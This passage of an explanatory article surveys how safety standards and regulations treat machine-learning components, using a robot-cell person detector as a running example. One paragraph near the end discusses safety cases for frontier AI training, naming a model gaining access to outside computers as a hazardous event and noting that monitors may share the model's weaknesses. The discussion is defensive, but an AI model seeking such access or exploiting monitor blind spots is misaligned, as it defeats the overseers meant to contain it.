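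Trained models may share even more errors, because developers often use similar data and methods. Recent measurements of this come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13%. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs.

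*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three models had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

These results can't be used to estimate how often two person detectors would miss the same worker. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, which doesn't show how often two models go wrong together. Also, a detector that misses a worker isn't choosing among several wrong answers. Still, the results are a good reason to reject any calculation that simply multiplies the miss rates of several networks.

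*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much a system's accuracy depends on the way it combines answers from several models. The best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 was correct on only 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

The last figure is the relevant one for a guard that can always stop the machine. With 15 detectors, the arm could stop whenever any of them reported a person, and nobody would need to know which one was right. The arm would also stop needlessly more often. However, all 15 language models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, about 1 in 60. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong together on only about 1 in 33,000 questions, even if each model was wrong half the time.

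Morikawa and Matsubara recommend making redundant networks different, either by having separate teams use different models and training data or by giving each network a different kind of input. Different inputs would protect the crouching worker better, because three teams could all forget to photograph people in grey overalls. A thermal camera would detect his body heat instead of the colour of his overalls, though it might miss him on a hot day.

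### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check the images going into a network and stop the arm when one looks unlike the training data. Of the two common methods Dietterich describes, one measures the distance from the new image to the nearest training image, and the other estimates how probable the new image is. Both usually compare the network's internal values for the images, because distances between raw pixels are not useful.

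In a 2022 experiment, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six classes of picture and then showed it pictures from four new classes. The network represented most of the new pictures differently from the known classes, but it represented many others so similarly that a monitor could not tell them apart. This happened because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. Larger networks trained on more varied data have brought major improvements, but according to Dietterich, no method can guarantee to detect everything new.

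False alarms are the other difficulty. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), Liang, Li and Srikant compared two methods, each set to wrongly reject 5% of familiar pictures. The older method accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar pictures, and theirs accepted 4.3%. However, the unfamiliar pictures came from a completely different collection, which makes them easier to spot than a familiar scene with one unusual detail.

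A false-alarm rate of 5% would also be useless in the robot cell. The camera takes 108,000 pictures an hour, so the monitor would raise 5,400 false alarms every hour. Even a monitor that rejected one familiar picture in a million would stop the arm about every nine hours.

Mohseni and colleagues describe other monitors. A second network can learn to predict when the first will make a mistake, or the first can output no answer when its confidence is low. A third method runs the same network many times with random parts switched off and checks how much the answers vary. One such design needed 128 runs per picture, which would mean 3,840 runs a second for the cell's camera.

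None of these monitors is likely to help the worker in grey overalls. If the network has no feature that separates him from the floor, a picture of him resembles one of an empty floor, which is probably the most familiar picture. The monitor then fails for the same reason as the detector, like the checker in the 5% of cases with a shared cause.

Unusual events after a mistake can also reveal a weakness. Dietterich recommends counting near misses, including those that don't appear in a system's own records. If a worker jumps back from the arm in time, the scanner may show that he was never too close. Engineers therefore need a way to calculate what would have happened if he had not jumped.

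### Hazards that only a learned component can detect

A simple checker must be able to measure the hazard. A radar can measure the distance to an obstacle, but it can't detect that a traffic light is red. In the robot cell, if a worker crouches behind a pallet as it moves through the opening, any device that lets the pallet through without recognising people will let him through too.

One way to guard against a learned component failing to detect a person is to add a second learned component with a different kind of sensor. The safety claim then depends on how often both components miss the same person, and engineers need statistical evidence for that.

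Where possible, it is better to change the surroundings so that a simple device is enough. The plant could bring in pallets through a hatch too low for a person and put a light curtain across the workers' entrance. A city could have its traffic lights transmit their colour by radio. This approach is limited on public roads because some hazards, such as a child about to run out from behind a parked car, send no signal.

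### When stopping is unsafe

The robot arm can stop if the guards of its cell give conflicting signals, but an aircraft in flight can't, and a car that brakes hard in the fast lane may cause a crash. Systems that can't safely stop at once have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a failure.

This makes redundancy harder to use. If one of two channels steers left and the other steers right, the system can't determine which is correct. With three channels it can follow the majority, but it then fails whenever two are wrong in the same way. Suppose each channel is wrong on 1 occasion in 1,000, independently of the others. A machine that can stop when any channel detects danger will miss the danger only if all three are wrong, which happens once in a billion occasions. A machine that follows the majority can fail when at least two are wrong, which happens about three times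 in a million.

If 5% of each channel's errors affect all three, both figures rise to at least 5 in 100,000. A wrong majority can also outvote a correct channel, as happened with the language models on the legal questions. A system with no safe default must pick out the right answer, and voting does this poorly when the channels make the same mistakes.

Designers can shorten how long a backup has to work. When a car's main perception system fails, a simpler one might need only ten seconds to bring the car to the side of the road. If the backup fails once in 10,000 hours, its chance of failing in those ten seconds is about 1 in 3.6 million. This assumes that the backup was working when the main system failed, and that whatever disabled the main system, such as fog, has not disabled the backup too.

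A human driver is the most common backup. Mohseni and colleagues suggest warning the driver to take over when a monitor detects an error, but in the Tempe crash the operator looked up only about a second before impact.

ACAS Xu is also used on aircraft that can't stop. Proofs about its networks are practical because the networks receive five numbers from conventional sensors, but a driverless car usually needs a learned component to get such numbers from its cameras.

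## How standards and law now treat learned components

When a machine's safety function needs a learned component, the maker has to persuade an assessor that the component is good enough. Engineers can't list and count a trained network's failure modes as they can a limit switch's, so newer standards and laws call for other evidence, such as test data that cover every stated condition, a written argument for safety, or a review by an outside body.

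### One row in a table from 2010

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 includes artificial intelligence for "fault correction" in a table of techniques for designing safety software. The table marks it "not recommended" for SIL 2, 3 and 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. A developer may still use a technique marked "not recommended" after explaining why in writing and getting the assessor to agree. The robot cell needs SIL 2, the lowest level at which the technique is not recommended.

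Many engineers take the row to cover AI of every kind. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* summarises it as advice against using AI above SIL 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) gives the same interpretation and connects it to the properties software should have under the standard. AI may make it harder to show that a program is correct, free of design faults, simple, predictable and testable.

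Braband and Schäbe read the row more narrowly. The standard describes the technique as programs that forecast faults, correct them and support maintenance. In the light curtain, such a program might detect that a receiver has failed and keep the curtain running by estimating that beam's state from neighbouring beams. The curtain would then behave differently after a fault, in ways that are hard to predict. The next row in the table, for systems that reconfigure themselves while running, has the same mark. A person detector doesn't correct faults in the guard, because its normal function is to recognise people.

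The narrow reading fits the wording better. The explanation even assumes that the program's rules come directly from the specification rather than being learned from data. But the maker of the detector gains little from this reading, because even without the mark, the detector is still safety software under IEC 61508, and the maker still has no complete specification and no code that a reviewer can usefully read. The concerns about predictability and testing apply under both readings.

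According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, standards for railway software, the process industry and machinery are as strict about AI as the general standard, IEC 61508. The carmakers' standard, ISO 26262, doesn't mention AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* infers from this that carmakers may use AI, while Analog Devices infers that the advice in IEC 61508 applies to cars too. Analog Devices also notes that AI already seems to be widespread in new automotive technology.

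Braband and Schäbe point out that a risk assessment treats the control system as a black box, so the detector still needs the same SIL as the light curtain would. Only the rules for assessing it may differ.

### Technology classes and usage levels

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), known as TR 5469, was the two international standards bodies' first attempt to give general advice on the subject. It is a technical report, so it contains no binding requirements, but India has adopted the text unchanged as a national standard, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024).

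ISO/IEC explain that some learned models are easier to assess than others. If scientists understand how the inputs determine the output, as they do for how current heats a motor, engineers can compare the learned model with the known relationship. But engineers often use machine learning because no scientific model exists, and then it is hard to show that the learned model meets functional safety requirements.

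TR 5469 sorts AI by technology class and usage level. The technology class depends on how far existing functional safety methods work for the AI. According to the summary in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), engineers can develop and review class I with existing methods, class II only partly, and class III not at all. The usage level depends on what the AI does in the system. The table gives invented examples from the robot cell.

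| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions in a safety function | The person detector stops the arm |
| A2 | Works in a safety system without making its decisions | A network warns a technician that one of the curtain's receivers is weakening |
| B1 | Helps to develop a function that makes automatic decisions | A language model writes part of the curtain's program |
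| B2 | Helps with development in other ways | A language model drafts the installation checklist |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network plans the arm's movements and brings it close to people more often |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two | A network counts pallets |

If the person detector is the only guard at the opening, its usage level is A1. It can't be in technology class I, because nobody can specify its behaviour completely or review it as ordinary code. An assessor might put it in class II if they think extra methods, such as checks on the training data and statistical tests, can make up for the missing evidence, but would put it in class III if they doubt this. The class therefore depends partly on whether the assessor thinks those methods are enough, which is the judgement they wanted help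 with.

The small network that sets the arm's speed from one measured distance is an easier case. It has a written requirement and a proof, so an assessor could plausibly accept it as class II or even class I.

A designer can also lower the usage level. If a laser scanner and a short conventional program stop the arm regardless of the camera's output, the detector drops to level C or D, and its technology class matters much less. Similarly, in the hydrogen framework, a network predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread through a confined space and shows operators the result, while an independent shutdown system with conventional logic protects the plant. The framework puts the network at level D, which also allows developers to keep updating it during operation.

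Level D may be too lenient. If the display wrongly shows a room as free of hydrogen, an operator might walk in before the shutdown system has reacted. Level C would describe that risk better.

For AI that existing standards don't fully cover, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: collecting data, learning from the data and producing outputs. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes this process as it stood in a late draft. At each stage, engineers choose the properties they want, the questions these raise, the methods for answering them and the criteria for accepting the result. One property is that engineers can verify the network, and one of the questions it raises is "How to determine when verification is complete?", which engineers must answer for themselves.

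Engineers also have to choose what the criteria measure. Egawa and Mariani list criteria for single pixels, images, sequences of images and whole datasets. In the robot cell, the detector could meet a limit on missed images without ever detecting the worker in grey overalls. If he makes one in every 5,000 entries, all entries last equally long, and the detector misses only him, it still finds people in 99.98% of images. A limit on missed entries would reveal that he walks in undetected each time.

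### The third edition of IEC 61508

The IEC is including these classes in the third edition of IEC 61508. They are called "software technology classes" in the 2025 draft of part 4, which contains the definitions. Other drafts from that year differed in which classes they covered. The draft of part 1, which contains the general requirements, applied to class I and, with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II, but not to class III. The draft of part 3, which covers software, included all three.

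The summary of the final text of part 1 no longer lists the classes that the standard covers. The IEC says the change clarifies the scope on artificial intelligence and refers to external guidance. The IEC's summary of part 7, the overview of techniques, doesn't mention AI among the main changes. The new edition therefore seems to add few rules for learned components and mostly refers developers to outside guidance.

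The vote on the final text of part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, when the part was still listed as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the new edition as expected in early 2027. Until then, the 2010 edition and its disputed row remain in force.

According to a note in the draft of part 1, engineers can apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs a program of any class. The maker of the robot cell's camera could therefore analyse its computer in the usual way, with failure rates and diagnostic coverage, even if the network running on it is class III.

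The draft of part 3 keeps the IEC's old position that the probability of software failures "cannot in general be quantified", but that a developer can claim the numerical target if the function meets all the requirements. This is hard to reconcile with Braband and Schäbe's proposal to count a network's errors against the same limit as hardware failures. It also does not specify which additional requirements a developer needs to meet for class II.

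TS 22440 is meant to fill that gap. Part 1 will contain requirements, part 2 guidance and part 3 examples. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, says part 1 will cover methods, risk factors and architectures, and developers will use it with existing functional safety standards. According to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for part 2, specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together.

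ISO/IEC registered part 1 as a project in May 2024. Part 3 was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026. The third edition of IEC 61508, which refers developers to the series, could therefore appear before the series is complete.

*Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a blog post by the consultancy Gofore, expresses doubt that the field is ready. It predicts that these methods will mature at about the same time as a reliable AI app for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. It also describes the question of how much statistical testing is enough as still quite open.

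### Scenarios and data for cars

For cars, ISO 26262 covers faults and ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the car behaves dangerously in them. Developers must reduce the danger in known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting where it may drive. They must also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, through simulation and road tests, until the remaining risk meets a target they have set and justified.

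In the robot cell, a detector failing to see the worker in grey overalls is at first an unknown hazardous scenario. Once a tester discovers it, the scenario is known, and the plant can repaint the floor or change the uniforms. Instead of a complete specification, the assessor gets a list of conditions that trigger failures and evidence that further searching rarely finds new ones.

Testers can judge such evidence with a standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose they watch 10,000 entries and sort them into kinds of situation, and 20 kinds occur exactly once. The chance that the next entry is of a new kind is about 20 in 10,000, or 1 in 500. At two entries an hour, a new kind of situation arises about every 250 hours. Most of these will be harmless, but under the earlier calculation the detector is allowed to miss only one entry in 20 million. The estimate also depends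 on how the testers sort the entries. For example, if they don't record clothing, they won't count a worker in grey overalls as a new kind of situation.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both car standards to AI. It also covers some systems outside ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. The controller doesn't need to recognise anything on the road, but its errors could still be dangerous.

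ISO/PAS 8800 treats data much as older standards treat code. Developers write requirements for a dataset, design it, check it against the requirements and maintain it while the car is in use. For the person detector, one requirement might be 3,000 images of crouching workers, with at least 300 for each combination of overall colour and floor colour. An assessor can check that the images exist and are labelled correctly, but can't check that the list of colours and postures is complete.

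Developers also trace possible errors back to their causes and derive safety requirements from them. One annex gives an example using STPA, the hazard analysis method that Leveson developed for accidents in which no component fails. Other sections cover evidence from the field and require developers to revalidate and reapprove a system after retraining.

Developers put all this evidence into what ISO calls an assurance argument, which they write separately for each project. ISO explains that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for anyone to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Two carmakers could therefore justify similar detectors with quite different arguments.

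### Safety cases

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, is built around a safety case. It lists many topics and possible mistakes that developers must address, without prescribing particular methods. Developers must also choose measurements that will show whether the claims in the safety case still hold once the vehicle is in use.

For the robot cell, the main claim would be that the arm stops before anyone who enters can reach it. The maker would divide this into smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

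- The camera can see the whole floor. A technician checks this by placing markers in every corner.
- The relays cut the power when the detector reports a person. The failure table and a test of the circuit support this.
- The detector finds people in every listed condition. The evidence is a test on separate images for each condition.
- The list includes every condition that matters. The maker can point to hazard workshops, near misses and failed attempts to find new conditions.

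The first two claims resemble ordinary safety engineering. The third depends on how many independent tests the maker ran. The last is the weakest, because a list can look complete until somebody finds a missing item. Dividing the argument this way lets an assessor see how much depends on the last claim, though it doesn't make that claim stronger. The maker could then narrow the claim, for example by allowing only yellow uniforms in the cell.

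In September 2026, OpenAI called for developers to prepare safety cases before frontier training runs, which produce their most capable models. Developers could use several methods from functional safety in such a case. They could define each hazardous event separately, such as a model gaining access to outside computers during training, and give it a safe state, such as a halted run with the network disconnected. They could then compare how quickly a monitor would halt the run with how quickly the event could cause harm, as engineers do for a light curtain. They would also have to check whether the monitor shares weaknesses with the model, especially if the monitor is itself a model trained on similar data. Failure rates are harder to estimate because training keeps changing the weights, so a week without failures is evidence about an earlier version of the model. Much of the case would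 therefore have to depend on barriers outside the model, such as a network switch whose failure modes engineers can list.

### European aviation and machinery rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a method called learning assurance. Since developers can't trace requirements to a neural network's weights, EASA wants a detailed description of the operational design domain and evidence that the training and test data cover it. The developer also has to document the training, estimate how well the network handles new data, and check that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the trained one.

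A system that detects runways could have a domain defined by ranges of distance, altitude, approach angle and visibility. Reviewers can then look for parts of that domain with no data, such as steep approaches in fog, and ask for more. They would still not notice if the definition left out a property, such as the colour of the runway's surface.

EASA published an expanded version of its guidance in 2024 and released a first set of proposed rules for comment in November 2025. The guidance covers networks that finish learning before they enter service, so evidence about the version assessed at least applies to the version in the aircraft. Industry groups are working on matching standards, and Egawa and Mariani list a process standard, AS6983, and a working group of EUROCAE, the European organisation for aviation equipment standards.

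The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to take part in assessing safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The manufacturer can't approve such a component alone, even by following official European standards.

It is unclear whether this rule covers the robot cell's detector. Its maker could argue that the detector doesn't evolve, because its weights are frozen. This reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving". A regulator could reply that the detector's behaviour evolved during training and that the assessor faces the same difficulties either way. The regulator's argument makes more sense for safety, since freezing the weights doesn't reveal which workers the detector misses.

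The regulation also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their defined task and space. Software-based safety systems must be able to record data about their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. In the robot cell, these records could help an investigator find out what score the detector gave a worker who narrowly escaped injury.

The EU's AI Act adds general duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, suitable data, accuracy and human oversight. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

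### How much evidence is enough

Braband and Schäbe criticized a 2019 draft of UL 4600 for explaining what to argue but not how. They noted that the draft aims at "repeatable assessment of the thoroughness of a safety case". Its preface includes the warning that "Conformance with this standard is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle." Several of the other documents are open to a similar complaint, because they let the people involved decide how much evidence is needed.

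| Document | Main evidence | Who decides how much is enough |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010), for conventional software | Development techniques graded by SIL | Mostly the standard, with some judgement by the assessor |
| TR 5469 | Properties and acceptance criteria for each stage | The developer |
| ISO 21448 | Tests of known scenarios and a search for unknown ones | The developer, who must justify a target |
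| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data requirements and an argument for each project | The developer, subject to an evaluation of the argument |
| UL 4600 | A safety case | The developer and an independent assessor |
| EASA's proposals | Data that cover the stated domain, and a controlled training process | The developer and the aviation authority |
| Machinery Regulation | An assessment by an outside body | The manufacturer and the notified body |

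ISO's reason for this is that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly. That is a good argument against one fixed number of tests, because a network that guards a robot needs far more evidence than one that warns a technician about a dirty lens. A list of approved training methods would also soon be out of date.

However, IEC 61508 covers an equally wide range of equipment and still sets numerical targets based on the risk. The amount of testing needed to show that a target is met doesn't depend on the kind of network either. The person detector would need its 30 million failure-free hours however it was trained.

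A standard could use this without fixing the amount of evidence in advance. It could require developers to state the error rate they can tolerate, what counts as an independent trial, how many trials they ran and under what conditions. In the robot cell, the maker would have to state that the detector needs 60 million independent entries without a miss. If the maker had tested only 50,000, the assessor would see the shortfall and could ask what other evidence was meant to make up for it.

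Older rules for software didn't solve this problem either, as Bishop's criticism of the SIL techniques showed. But they gave assessors a common checklist, and many similar programs had worked well. For learned components, assessors have neither a settled checklist nor a comparable record of past performance, so they have to rely more on judgement.

In 2020, Braband and Schäbe knew of no published complete safety argument for any use of AI. The safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake, followed in 2022. An assessor could confirm that the brake meets its limit of 7% missed pedestrians and that the argument is complete, but would still have to decide whether 7% is acceptable.
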